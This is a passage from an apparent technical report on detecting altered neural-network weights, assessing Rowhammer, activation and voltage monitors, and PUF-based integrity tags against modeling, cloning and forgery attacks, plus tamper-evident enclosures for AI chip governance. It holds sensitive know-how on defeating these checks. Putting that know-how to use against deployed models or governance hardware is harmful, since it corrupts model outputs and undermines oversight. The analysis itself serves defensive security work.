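A Rowhammer attacker could rarely use this trick, because it takes at least five flips at exact positions within a 16-byte block, and such a block has only 0.004 flippable bits on average at the median rate of 33 per million. An attacker who can write to memory could use it every time. The paper acknowledges that five or more flips can escape detection if they form a valid codeword, and that an attacker could predict the bit stream after seeing about 40 bits of it. It suggests a small cipher as a better source for the stream, but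 z would still cancel out. A keyed MAC would prevent the attack. The paper claims no cryptographic guarantee for the scheme, and this attack makes that an important limitation.

### Monitoring activations

A device can look for the effects of altered weights instead of checking the weights themselves. DeepDyve (2020) runs a smaller second network and compares its outputs with those of the main network. Meyers and colleagues point out that the device then has to store and run an additional model.

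Rahaman and colleagues use small hardware counters to record statistics about each layer's activations, the values it passes to the next layer. These statistics include the share of values near zero and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier compares the statistics with a profile of the intact model to decide whether an attack has taken place. If so, the device looks for the layers that have changed most and resets any extreme weights in them to the layer's average.

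| Model | Flips | Attacks detected | Accuracy before | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 97.8% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B | 20 | 93% | 85% | 25% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 82% | 67.3% | 22% | 27% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 74% | 91% | 1.25% | 9% |

Repair works best when a flip makes a weight extreme, as often happens in floating-point formats. In an 8-bit layer, a flipped sign bit might turn 85 into −43, which could be hard to tell from a normal weight. Even in floating point, flipping the signs of 100 large weights reduced another ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and repair restored it only to 46.9%.

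The attacker in these tests may know the design, including which statistics the counters record. In ResNet-18 and ViT-B, the monitor still detected at least 93.8% of attacks designed to keep those statistics normal. Small changes were harder to detect. The monitor detected 70–75% of flips in the mantissa, the 23 lowest bits of a 32-bit floating-point number, with false alarms in 10–15% of cases. In a separate test, it detected 91.3% of single random flips, compared with the roughly 79% that the rates for the separate bit groups would suggest if those flips had been spread evenly over all 32 bits.

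False alarms are a practical problem even at the lower rates of 3–4% that the paper reports for most attacks. If a camera processes 30 images per second and the monitor judges each one separately, a 3% rate means nearly one false alarm every second. The device would have to combine many decisions before stopping the network.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds 3–4% to an accelerator's area, about 2.5% to its energy use and 9–12% to its running time. With only 20 counters, the added running time falls to 6.3% and the detection rate is 93.6%. However, the detection figures come from a combination of three classifiers running in software on a GPU, while the overhead figures come from a small neural network meant for the chip.

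### Monitoring the supply voltage

Meyers and colleagues monitor the chip's supply voltage to look for faults in the network. Altered weights change the network's activations, so different circuits switch on and off and the voltage changes slightly. Signals travel more slowly at lower voltage, so a chain of delay elements can serve as a voltage sensor. The detector adds up the sensor's readings over short time windows, compares each sum with a threshold and combines the results in a weighted vote.

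A single run of the network is often too noisy to judge. In one example, the detector flags 95% of faulty runs but also 36% of normal ones. If the device raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least nine of 11 runs, and errors in different runs are independent, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3% and the detection rate rises to 98.5%.

The researchers tested three binary networks on FPGAs, two for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. They flipped up to 10% of the weights at random and did not model a deliberate attacker. They detected over 99% of faults in the digit networks, without false alarms, by combining several runs. At 30 images per second, detection took 0.1 to 1.4 seconds for fault rates between 1% and 10%. They could not detect a 1% fault rate in the traffic-sign network within an acceptable time, although those faults reduced accuracy by less than half a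 percentage point.

The detector uses about 0.1% of the smaller FPGA's lookup tables, and the four sensors use another 3.9%. The detector also finds faults in the network's logic, which no check of the stored weights could reveal. But it is probably not sensitive enough to catch a targeted attack. One of the digit networks has about 334,000 weights, so even a 1% fault rate means more than 3,000 flips.

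### Where the reference value is kept

Rahaman and colleagues argue that Rowhammer can flip bits in the weights but cannot disable the monitor. The weights take up many megabytes and so have to be in DRAM, while the monitor's counters, settings and classifier need only a few kilobytes of on-chip SRAM and registers. Rowhammer does not affect these types of memory, and ordinary software cannot address them. Their small size also makes further protection practical. An error-correcting code would add only a few hundred bytes, and two more copies of the classifier would add 0.086 square millimeters, about the size of the whole monitor for a small network.

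This is a good argument against Rowhammer, but lasers and voltage changes can also disturb on-chip memory. Rahaman and colleagues exclude attackers who physically tamper with the chip, and acknowledge that the monitor is insecure if someone takes over the trusted firmware that configures it.

The same argument supports a simpler design. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, and the weights of Llama-3-8B come in 291 arrays, including the small normalization weights that CoarseHammer attacks, so one hash per array would take 9.3 kB. The device could check the publisher's digital signature at start-up, keep the 291 hashes on the chip, and check the weights against them at every read. It would detect a single flipped bit in any array, and a Rowhammer attacker could not change the stored hashes. None of these values is secret, so the design needs neither a secret key nor a PUF.

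The main drawback is that the device has to read an entire array, often tens of megabytes, before it can check the weights. Tags for 64-byte blocks would detect a change sooner and locate it, but 125 million of them would not fit on the chip. They would have to be MACs stored in DRAM, and a PUF would be useful for the MAC key only if the tags had to last across restarts.

A secret derived from a PUF would do less for the other defenses. In a masked checksum like the simplified one above, it could give each chip a different mask, so an attacker who learned one mask could not use it on another chip. But an attacker who could rewrite a two-bit checksum would still have a one-in-four chance of guessing the right value.

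A PUF could replace the seed that *SANAI* stores in fuses, so that the weights are scattered differently on each chip. An attacker who extracted one chip's key could then target only that chip. But the hidden parity would give each chip a different set of low-order weight bits, so the publisher's signature on the original file would no longer match the weights in memory. Each device would have to verify the original file before adding the parity itself. A PUF would not make the checker circuit any harder to fool, because the attack on it works with any seed.

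The two monitors make their decisions without a key. A PUF-derived key could protect their profiles and thresholds in flash storage before the chip loads them. This might help the voltage detector, whose thresholds can be changed while it is running, but the circuit would also have to reject unauthorized changes. Rahaman and colleagues suggest checking their classifier's settings against a hash stored in on-chip fuses, a check that requires no secret.

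## Can an attacker predict or copy the responses?

A PUF response tag protects a block of weights only if an attacker who alters the block cannot predict how the chip will respond to the new contents. "Unclonable" often means only that nobody can build a second chip, which does not rule out prediction. Attackers have learned to predict the responses of nearly every electrical PUF that accepts enough challenges to tag a network, so they rarely need a second chip.

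### What "unclonable" has to mean

A PUF is physically unclonable if nobody, including its manufacturer, can build another device that gives the same responses. It is mathematically unclonable if nobody can write a program that computes its responses. The two-switch toy chip from the first section is only physically unclonable. No factory could reproduce its timing imbalances, but anyone who knows the four numbers can work out all its responses by hand.

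Plaga and Koob (2012), in *A formal definition and a new security mechanism of physical unclonable functions*, write that a PUF must be unclonable to be secure, but not to count as a PUF. They add that the laws of physics allow a PUF that is unclonable in both senses. Van Dijk and Jin (2023) consider a PUF design broken once a trained model predicts its responses with significant accuracy, even if nobody can copy the device.

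An attacker who wants to forge a tag needs neither a copy nor a complete program, since one correct response for one harmful block is enough. Cryptographers call the property that rules this out unforgeability, and define it by a game. *Quantum Lock* (2021) gives a version that covers both ordinary and quantum PUFs. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Setup: someone makes the PUF and fixes the public parameters.
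2. Learning: the attacker obtains the responses to q challenges, c₁ to c_q. An adaptive attacker chooses each challenge after seeing the earlier responses.
3. Challenge: the attacker receives or chooses a new challenge c\* and submits a guess r\*. A test compares the guess with the PUF's real response, allowing for noise.

The PUF is unforgeable if every attacker with feasible computing time and a feasible q satisfies

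Pr[the test accepts r\* for c\*, and c\* is not among c₁ … c_q] ≤ ε

for some very small ε. A random guess at an unbiased n-bit response succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ if the test allows no errors, so ε cannot be smaller than that. Armknecht, Maes and colleagues, in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*, favor fixed security levels that engineers can measure, because it is generally unknown whether predicting a PUF is as hard as any recognized mathematical problem.

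The definition also depends on who chooses c\*. The referee draws it at random in universal unforgeability, which the PUF literature usually calls selective, while the attacker chooses it in existential unforgeability. *Quantum Lock* considers the universal kind sufficient for most PUF applications. That is reasonable for authentication, where the server chooses the challenge, but tags need the existential kind because the attacker decides how to alter the block. An attacker with an imperfect model of the PUF can try thousands of harmful versions of a block on another computer and use the one whose response they can predict most confidently.

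### Each stored tag gives away a pair

*PUFs at a Glance* (Rührmair and Holcomb, 2014) describes a basic authentication scheme in which a bank records challenge-response pairs for a card, uses a few at each transaction and then erases them. An eavesdropper on this scheme collects pairs slowly. But a device that stores response tags beside its weights exposes a pair for every block at once to an attacker who can read the memory. The attacker computes each challenge from the weights and their address, using the public rule, and reads the response from the tag. Hashing the weights first does not prevent this, because anyone can compute the hash. A nonce prevents it only if the attacker cannot read the nonce.

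ResNet-18 needs about 183,000 tags, one for each 64-byte block. The number of challenge-response pairs that each PUF circuit exposes depends on how the device produces each 128-bit tag.

| Source of each 128-bit tag | Pairs per circuit, ResNet-18 | Pairs per circuit, eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 circuits, one shared challenge per block | 183,000 | 125 million |
| One circuit, 128 challenges per block | 23.4 million | 16 billion |

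A nonce that changes at each start protects against replay but also produces a new set of pairs. If the attacker can read it, six starts give more than a million pairs per circuit even in the arrangement with 128 circuits.

### How many pairs a modeling attack needs

In a modeling attack, the attacker starts with a formula for the PUF that contains some unknown numbers. The attacker adjusts these numbers until the formula reproduces the recorded responses, then uses it to predict new ones. According to Rührmair and Holcomb, this usually requires several hundred to a few million challenge-response pairs, depending on the PUF's design.

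A 64-switch arbiter PUF is near the bottom of this range. Its response is the sign of a weighted sum with 65 unknown numbers. Learning theory gives a rough estimate of d/(2ε) random, noise-free examples to learn such a function with d unknowns to an error rate of ε. An attacker would therefore need about 3,250 challenge-response pairs to reach an error rate of 1%. If one circuit produces every bit of the tags, 26 tags provide enough pairs, and they cover less than 2 kB of weights. With 128 separate circuits, the attacker would need more tags, but the full set for ResNet-18 would reduce the error to about 0.02% per bit. About 98% of the forged tags would then be correct in all 128 bits.

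Designers have tried to make the formula harder to learn. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) describes several variants, including the XOR arbiter PUF. In this design, several arbiter chains receive the same challenge and the circuit XORs their outputs, so the response is no longer the sign of a single sum. In *Lattice PUF*, Wang, Xi and Orshansky (2020) attacked a four-chain version with a neural network that had four hidden layers of 100 neurons. After training on at most a million pairs, the network predicted new responses with an error below 2%.

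If an attacker predicts each bit with a 2% error rate and the errors are independent, 7.5% of forged 128-bit tags would be correct in every bit, compared with one random guess in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the device tolerated up to six wrong bits to allow for noise, about 98% of the forged tags would pass. If a single circuit produces every bit of each tag, an attacker can collect a million challenge-response pairs from about 7,800 tags, or 4% of the tags for ResNet-18.

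Delvaux, Peeters and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs* that adding more chains makes the responses harder to learn but also noisier. If each chain gives a wrong bit 5% of the time, the XOR of four chains is wrong 17% of the time, and the XOR of eight is wrong 28%.

More elaborate designs have also failed. The interpose PUF feeds the output of one XOR arbiter PUF into the challenge of another. Its designers claimed a proof of resistance, which assumed that XOR arbiter PUFs were hard to learn. Wang and colleagues explain that later attacks disproved this assumption, and their own neural network predicted an interpose PUF's responses with less than 2% error. Strieder, Frisch and Pehl (2021), in *Machine Learning of Physical Unclonable Functions using Helper Data*, write that every PUF with many challenges, and every attempt to protect one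 in challenge-response protocols, has eventually been successfully attacked. Optical PUFs, in which a laser shines through a token full of tiny glass spheres, had resisted all modeling attacks as of 2014, according to Rührmair and Holcomb. But the laser must be aligned very precisely, which makes optical PUFs impractical for most devices.

Recent papers have not changed this. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that a large number of challenges does not make a PUF unpredictable and that designers must test resistance to modeling separately. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) calls its new circuit effectively non-learnable after tests with five learning models. The models fitted the training pairs almost perfectly but did not learn to predict new ones. Such tests cannot rule out that another model would do better. Wang and colleagues make this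 point about all resistance shown only by experiment.

### Copying a PUF made of memory cells

Memory-based PUFs avoid the modeling problem because each cell behaves independently. Armknecht and colleagues consider it fairly safe to assume that knowing some cells' values does not help an attacker predict others. But an attacker can record all the values in a table if there are few enough cells.

Suppose a device hashes each block into 128 addresses in an array of 2²⁰ (about a million) cells and uses those cells' values as the tag. Each tag would reveal 128 cells. About 38,000 tags would reveal 99% of the array, and the 183,000 tags of ResNet-18 would cover each cell 22 times on average. The attacker would then know nearly the whole array and could forge a tag for any block. To prevent this, the array would have to be much larger than the total number of tag bits. An array that used each cell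 only once would need 23.4 million cells for this small network.

A weak PUF that only supplies a MAC key does not have this problem. Its responses stay inside the chip, so an attacker has to extract them physically. Rührmair and Holcomb report that researchers have used laser stimulation to read the states of cells in a powered SRAM PUF. In 2013, the same researchers cloned an SRAM PUF by changing individual cells' start-up tendencies with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that removes or deposits material on an opened chip at a microscopic scale. The clone only has to match the original's start-up pattern, not every physical detail.

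Such attacks require physical access, expertise and expensive equipment, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that focused ion beams are becoming cheaper. A physical clone is most useful against the binding schemes in the earlier section, because it could run a model meant for the original chip. To forge tags, the attacker only has to read the pattern, combine it with the public helper data and compute the key.

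PUF researchers once hoped that opening the chip would change the PUF enough to destroy its secret. Armknecht and colleagues object that nobody had tested this for the proposed PUFs built from ordinary chip circuits. Delvaux and colleagues list several later successful attacks, some of them invasive. They add that there has been little work on countermeasures, so unprotected PUFs may simply be easy targets, like unprotected key storage.

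### Hiding the responses

The simplest defense is to keep outsiders from sending challenges to the PUF. Designers of authentication schemes usually assume that anyone who holds the chip can send them, but an integrity check can place the PUF behind the memory interface and permanently disable its test connection after manufacture. This is easy to implement and stops the attacker from choosing challenges, unless malicious software can make the interface tag any data the software writes. It does not stop an attacker from collecting challenge-response pairs from tags in readable memory.

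A controlled PUF uses one hash to turn the data into a challenge and a second to turn the response into the tag, so the raw response never leaves the chip. A modeling attack usually improves its formula step by step, based on how many response bits it predicts correctly. The second hash removes this feedback, because a prediction with 127 of 128 response bits correct produces a completely different tag. Delvaux and colleagues state that a strong hash can fully remove the threat of modeling. They put the typical size of a lightweight hash circuit at 1,500 gate equivalents, the area of 1,500 simple logic gates.

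Error correction adds more overhead. One wrong response bit would change the whole tag, so the chip has to correct each block's response before the second hash. It also needs helper data for every block, and that data can reveal the PUF's behavior.

Strieder and colleagues show how. In the repetition code from the section on keys, each helper bit is a response bit XORed with a secret bit, and all the positions in a group share the same secret bit. If the attacker XORs two helper bits from one group, the secret bit cancels:

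W₁ ⊕ W₂ = (X₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (X₂ ⊕ S) = X₁ ⊕ X₂

The attacker learns whether the two responses were equal without seeing either one. A neural network trained on enough of these comparisons learns to predict the PUF. For a SUM PUF, which adds up speed differences between pairs of ring oscillators, 800 challenges and helper bits were enough to leave only one bit of the key unknown. If each tag used 128 response bits, seven tags would expose more than 800 helper bits. Other error-correcting codes were also vulnerable. Since attackers can learn all current PUFs with many challenges, Strieder and colleagues consider limiting the number of challenges the only really secure defense, but a device that needs a new challenge for every block cannot adopt it.

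The device could instead hide the tags. A large accelerator might have room on the chip for ResNet-18's tags, which take up 2.9 MB, but the tags for a model with eight billion weights take up 2 GB. The device could keep encrypted tags in ordinary memory, but the chip would then need a secret key, and with that key it could compute MACs without the strong PUF.

### A PUF with a proof

Wang and colleagues designed their lattice PUF so that learning to predict it would mean breaking a public-key cryptosystem. The chip uses an SRAM PUF to derive a secret list of 160 numbers, each from 0 to 255. A challenge consists of another list of 160 numbers and a single number b. The chip multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, subtracts the sum from b and keeps the remainder modulo 256. The response is 1 if the remainder is closer to 128 than to 0 (counting 255 as next to 0), and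 0 otherwise.

A smaller version uses vectors of two numbers and arithmetic modulo 16. If s = (3, 5) and a = (2, 7), then 3·2 + 5·7 = 41, which is 9 modulo 16. Subtracting 9 from b = 1 gives −8, or 8 modulo 16, so the response is 1. Subtracting 9 from b = 10 gives 1, so the response is 0.

This calculation is the decryption step of a cryptosystem based on a problem called learning with errors. The challenge is the ciphertext, and the response is the decrypted bit. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits to make unlimited training pairs, so if a program could learn to predict responses from such pairs, it could decrypt messages without the private key. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, even with a quantum computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that a successful attack on their version would take 2¹²⁸ operations. In tests with up to a million pairs, every learning method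 they tried did little better than guessing.

The proof covers only attackers who observe challenges without choosing them, and only challenges produced by encryption. An attacker who can choose challenges can try all 256 values of *b* with the same *a*. The value of *b* at which the response switches gives one equation about the secret *s*, and 160 such equations reveal all of *s*. The designers prevent this by mixing a counter into each challenge, so that *a* changes every time. An integrity check has to repeat a challenge later, so it would need to store the counter value with each tag or form *a* and *b* by hashing the weights. Hashing also prevents the attacker from keeping *a* fixed, but the challenges would no longer come from encryption, so the proof would need to be extended.

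On an FPGA, the lattice PUF's own logic took 45 slices, which are small groups of circuits on the chip. A controlled PUF took 127, and AES, a standard cipher, took 80 with a key derived from a PUF. The lattice PUF needs another 233 slices to correct errors in its 1,280-bit secret. It takes 52 microseconds to produce one response bit, so a single circuit would need about 20 minutes to tag ResNet-18. More importantly, like a MAC, it is a function computed with a stable secret key. AES can compute MACs over any data the device chooses with a 128-bit key, so the lattice PUF offers an integrity check little beyond a smaller circuit.

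### An attacker who cannot read the memory

All the modeling attacks on tags require challenge-response pairs, and an attacker limited to blind bit flips has none. Such an attacker may know every weight, because the model is public, but does not know this chip's tags.

Against this attacker, the PUF can be completely learnable as long as flipped weights change its response in a way that the attacker cannot anticipate. If e marks the weight bits that flip and t the tag bits that flip, the requirement is

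Pr[PUF(f(D ⊕ e, A, N)) = T ⊕ t] ≤ ε

for every e and t that the attacker can cause, where e changes at least one bit. Delvaux and colleagues describe research that estimates how often an average arbiter PUF gives the same response to two related challenges. Any departure from one half can help a blind attacker, but hashing the weights first solves the problem.

With such a hash, however, the PUF adds little protection against Rowhammer. If the device stored a plain 128-bit hash beside each block, an attacker could compute the correct hash of the altered block. But writing it over the old one would require flipping about 64 particular bits, and few of the stored hashes would contain even one bit that Rowhammer can flip.

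One leaked copy of the memory could give a blind attacker enough pairs to model the PUF. The attacker still could not use Rowhammer to write the predicted tags, but could use the model to look for bit flips that leave a tag unchanged. With 128-bit tags, this search would almost certainly fail. ResNet-18 has about 3,100 flippable bits at the median rate of 33 per million, so with 16-bit tags there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them can be flipped without changing its tag. The attacker could then flip that bit without first setting off an alarm.

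Predictable responses are most dangerous when the attacker can read and rewrite memory, for example through a compromised operating system or a device on the memory bus. This attacker can defeat a plain hash or a learnable PUF, but not a MAC whose key stays on the chip.

### PUFs that reveal an opened package

Some PUFs react to physical tampering. In a coating PUF, the manufacturer covers the chip with a layer whose electrical properties vary randomly, and sensors underneath measure these properties to produce responses. Damage to the layer changes the responses, so the coating also protects the circuits below it. According to Armknecht and colleagues, the coating adds a costly manufacturing step, and the number of sensors limits how much unique information it can provide.

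This property matters for proposals for AI hardware governance, which would have chips report how much computing a developer has used or refuse to run without a license. The chip's owner may want to defeat these functions and has unlimited physical access. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an enclosure whose manufacturing variations produce a secret key. If someone drills into the enclosure, it no longer produces the correct key, and data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable. While the chip runs, the sensors used to derive the key also monitor the enclosure and can delete the key if they detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues contrast this with an SRAM PUF, which does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

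Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describe using such PUFs to prove remotely that nobody has tampered with a chip. They report limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. AI accelerators also need strong cooling and fast connections to other chips, and both have to pass through the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also raise concerns about false alarms in large clusters. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day.

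An intact enclosure doesn't show that the weights inside it are unaltered. If Rowhammer flips a weight's sign bit, the enclosure's responses stay the same, the chip derives the right key, and the network runs with the altered weight. An enclosure can keep out lasers, probes and devices on the memory bus if it covers the memory as well as the processor. The chip still has to check the data to detect flips caused by software, and it could use the enclosure's key to compute the MACs.

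## Are the responses stable and fast enough?

A device that checks a PUF response tag on every 64-byte block of a model with eight billion one-byte weights would have to compare 125 million new physical measurements with stored ones each time it runs the model. A language model runs once for each word fragment it produces. Each measurement takes time, and the measurements vary slightly even if nobody has touched the weights.

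### Choosing a tolerance

*PUF Enrollment and Life Cycle Management* (Ali Pour, Beroulle et al.) puts the error rate of raw PUF responses at around 3–10% of bits. At an error rate of 5%, a 128-bit response has 6.4 wrong bits on average, and only about one response in 710 has none. A device that required an exact match would reject nearly every intact block, so it has to accept any response that differs from the stored tag in at most t bits.

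*Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024) describes the resulting trade-off for devices that prove their identity. A higher threshold rejects fewer genuine responses but accepts more false ones. For weights, a false rejection is a false alarm about an intact block, and a false acceptance is an altered block that passes. *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection* (2021) calculates both rates from the binomial distribution, which assumes that bits go wrong independently. If the device hashes the weights first, each bit of an altered block's response matches the tag with probability 1/2, so for 128 bits and an error rate of 5%:

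- false alarm = Σ C(128, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹²⁸⁻ʲ, over j = t + 1 to 128
- false acceptance = Σ C(128, j) / 2¹²⁸, over j = 0 to t

Here C(128, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits differ. With a tolerance of 20 bits, the first sum is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 2⁵¹. The tag loses strength because about 2⁷⁷ responses are close enough to pass, whereas an exact comparison would accept only one. The last column of the table gives the strength in bits, so 51 means that an altered block passes once in 2⁵¹ tries.

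| Wrong bits tolerated | False alarm rate per block | False alarms per pass (125 million blocks) | Effective strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 125 million | 128 bits |
| 10 | 5.7% | 7.1 million | 80 bits |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 200 | 51 bits |
| 25 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12 | 40 bits |
| 30 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00002 | 31 bits |

At ten word fragments per second, a tolerance of 20 would produce about 2,000 false alarms every second, even though it looks generous for a single block. A tolerance of 30 would cut that to about one every 72 minutes. That leaves 31 bits of strength, which is probably enough against Rowhammer because the attacker has few altered versions of a block to try and nearly every failed try sets off an alarm.

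The tolerance does more harm if the attacker can rewrite tags and has partly learned to predict the PUF. If the check allows 20 wrong bits and the device's reading has 5% noise, forgeries would pass about three-quarters of the time when the attacker's model gets 10% of the bits wrong.

Chips with similar responses are another danger. In *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA*, a 2016 paper, two chips' responses differed in 29.7% of bits, well short of the ideal 50%. An attacker could buy a second chip of the same design, use it to tag the altered block and copy the tag across. If 128-bit responses differed at that rate and the check allowed up to 20 mismatched bits, the copied tag would pass about once in 5,800 tries.

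The table also assumes that the stored tag has no errors. Researchers usually average many readings to get such a reference, but a device with 125 million blocks to tag might read each one only once. If the stored tag and a later reading had independent errors in 5% of their bits, they would differ in 9.5%, and about one block in 106 would cause a false alarm at a tolerance of 20. The increase in false alarms would be smaller in practice, because errors tend to come from the same few unstable cells.

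Those unstable cells also make the binomial formula unreliable. *DUFT* reports that a correction scheme sized from the average error rate per bit would have been much too weak for its SRAM chips, so the paper uses the measured spread of errors instead. For the arbiter PUF from 2016, by contrast, the fitted binomial curve predicted far more distances above six bits than were found in 10,000 comparisons of its responses. A designer therefore has to measure the extreme cases on the actual chip, and confirming a false alarm rate below one in a billion takes billions of readings.

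### Heat, voltage and age

Temperature seems to matter more than supply voltage, at least for SRAM PUFs. In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 boards each of two closely related microcontrollers. For each board, they averaged 50 readings at 25 °C as a reference, then compared new readings with it.

| Microcontroller | Error rate at 10 °C | At 25 °C | At 50 °C |
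|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

Even these small differences matter, because the number of false alarms rises steeply with the error rate. At 7.72%, a 128-bit tag with a tolerance of 20 would give about 100,000 false alarms per pass, roughly 500 times as many as at 5%. The worst single reading of the second microcontroller had 11.4% of its bits wrong. Zeinzinger and colleagues could not explain why two such similar chips behaved so differently, so a designer cannot safely assume that a chip will have the same error rate as a related product.

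They also tried to recover 128-bit fingerprints with a fuzzy extractor. A version that tolerated five wrong bits worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C, while one that tolerated eight worked at all three temperatures. The result depends on the difference in temperature between the two readings. A device that tags its own weights could therefore wait until it has warmed up to tag them, although the first checks after a cold start would then be noisy.

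*PUF for the Commons* (Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2023) reviews earlier measurements over a wider range. In one study, the noise nearly doubled between 20 °C and 80 °C. In another, it rose from 6% of bits to 10% at −40 °C and 80 °C. Changing the supply voltage by 10% either way had little effect on SRAM PUFs. *ioPUF+* (2025), which builds a PUF from the resistors at a chip's input and output pins, likewise found that at most 2.1% of bits (about four) were wrong when the voltage changed.

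PUFs that measure delays can be more stable in simulation. *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) simulated changes in temperature and voltage and found error rates of 1.8% for an arbiter PUF and 1.3% for a ring-oscillator PUF. But Kietzmann and colleagues cite measurements in which SRAM PUFs withstood changing conditions better than arbiter PUFs.

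Aging adds errors more slowly. When an SRAM cell holds its preferred state, the transistor with the lower threshold voltage is switched on and gradually wears. Its threshold rises, so the cell drifts toward balance and its starting state becomes less predictable. For *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 Arduino boards on and off about ten times a minute for two years. The average error rate, measured against each board's first reading, rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. An earlier test that sped up aging with heat and high voltage found a rise from 5.3% to 7.2%.

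The team works at Intrinsic-ID, which sells SRAM PUF technology, but it ran a long test and reported a measurable decline. The boards stayed at room temperature, so we can infer little from the result about an accelerator that runs hot for years. Ali Pour and colleagues describe a simple remedy for SRAM in which the chip stores the inverse of each cell's start-up value while it runs, so that wear reinforces the cell's bias toward its start-up value. They add that delay PUFs age less because the two paths being compared slow down together.

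Tags can stay valid for years only if their reference does too. The device could renew the tags from time to time, but it would have to verify the weights first, or it might give an altered block a valid tag.

### Reducing the errors

A device can discard its unstable bits. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects stable cells in advance and reports error rates of 1% at 25 °C, 1.33% at 40–80 °C and 1.67% after five hours of aging. This suits a key, which always uses the same cells. A response tag can use any cell or challenge, depending on the weights, so the device would need a list of stable cells for its whole array or a mask for every block. Masks of 128 bits would add another 2 GB for a model with eight billion weights. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* lists such storage among the drawbacks of filtering, along with longer enrollment,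 slower responses and higher energy use.

Repeating the measurement also helps. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five readings would reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.12%. In *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT*, Lehn, Ahr and Schotten (2026) tested voting on six microcontrollers and found that the gains diminished beyond about five readings. Each vote required cutting power to the memory and restoring it, which is impossible for an accelerator in the middle of a computation. They also tested Hamming codes, which can correct one error in each short group of bits. If a group has two errors, the simpler codes may flip a correct bit and create a third, so correction sometimes made short responses worse.

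Lehn and colleagues found that longer responses widened the gap between the lowest threshold that would reject at most 1% of genuine responses and the highest that would accept at most one false response in a million. Increasing the length from 64 to 2,048 bits widened it by about 28 percentage points, whereas more votes and stronger Hamming codes each added about six points at 256 bits. They measured the genuine responses at a constant 21 °C and calculated the false ones from the binomial model.

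The same approach works for weights. Doubling the tag to 256 bits and the tolerance to 40 errors cuts false alarms at a 5% error rate from 200 per pass to about one in 144 passes. It also raises the effective strength from 51 to 99 bits, but the tags then take up half as much memory as the weights.

Another remedy, which needs fewer measurements, is to measure a block again only if its first response fails. At a tolerance of 20, this adds about 200 measurements to each pass, and if the errors were independent, an intact block would fail both readings only about once in 3,000 passes. An altered block gets two chances to be accepted, which reduces the check's strength by one bit. Remeasuring works well against random noise but poorly against heat or wear, because a cell whose usual value has changed will probably give the wrong bit again.

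Better hardware could remove most of the noise. *Reconfigurable Physical Unclonable Function based on SOT-MRAM Chips* (2025) uses an experimental magnetic memory and estimates an error rate of 3.29 × 10⁻⁵ at room temperature and normal voltage, about 474 times lower than without its reliability method. At that rate, a 128-bit tag would need to tolerate only four wrong bits to limit false alarms to about one a day at ten passes per second, and it would keep about 105 bits of strength. More money and storage can therefore probably solve the noise problem.

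### How quickly existing hardware can respond

Li and Merchant's survey, *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, compares 37 software PUFs, which use parts that a device already has, such as its memory or processor. Their average error rates range from nearly zero to 12.6%, and one PUF in a video-coding circuit had up to a third of its bits wrong. Li and Merchant warn that the test conditions varied too much for a strict comparison.

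The table shows their latencies and the time one such PUF would need to tag 125 million blocks one at a time.

| Type of PUF | Time per response | Usable while the device runs | Time for 125 million tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing errors in logic circuits | microseconds | mostly unclear | 125 seconds at 1 µs |
| DRAM read too quickly | 3–90 ms | yes | 4.3–130 days |
| SRAM at reduced voltage | about 125 ms | yes | 181 days |
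| SRAM start-up values | milliseconds to seconds | no | – |
| Motion sensors | seconds | yes | at least 4 years |
| DRAM disturbed by Rowhammer | 1–2 minutes | yes | 240–480 years |
| DRAM left without refresh | 1–6 minutes | in most designs | 240–1,400 years |

Li and Merchant consider the second type the most practical memory PUF for a running device. It reads DRAM before the cells have had enough time to deliver their values, and the resulting errors differ from chip to chip. In *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021), this method was orders of magnitude faster than waiting for unrefreshed cells to lose their charge, and its speed did not depend on temperature. But at 3 milliseconds per response, the device would need about 104 hours to check the model once.

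At 1 microsecond per tag, the check would take just over two minutes. A model that produces ten word fragments per second reads all its weights every tenth of a second, so the device would need 1,250 PUFs working in parallel to keep up. This assumes that each PUF produces all 128 bits of a tag within that microsecond. If each produced only one bit per microsecond, the device would need 160,000 PUFs.

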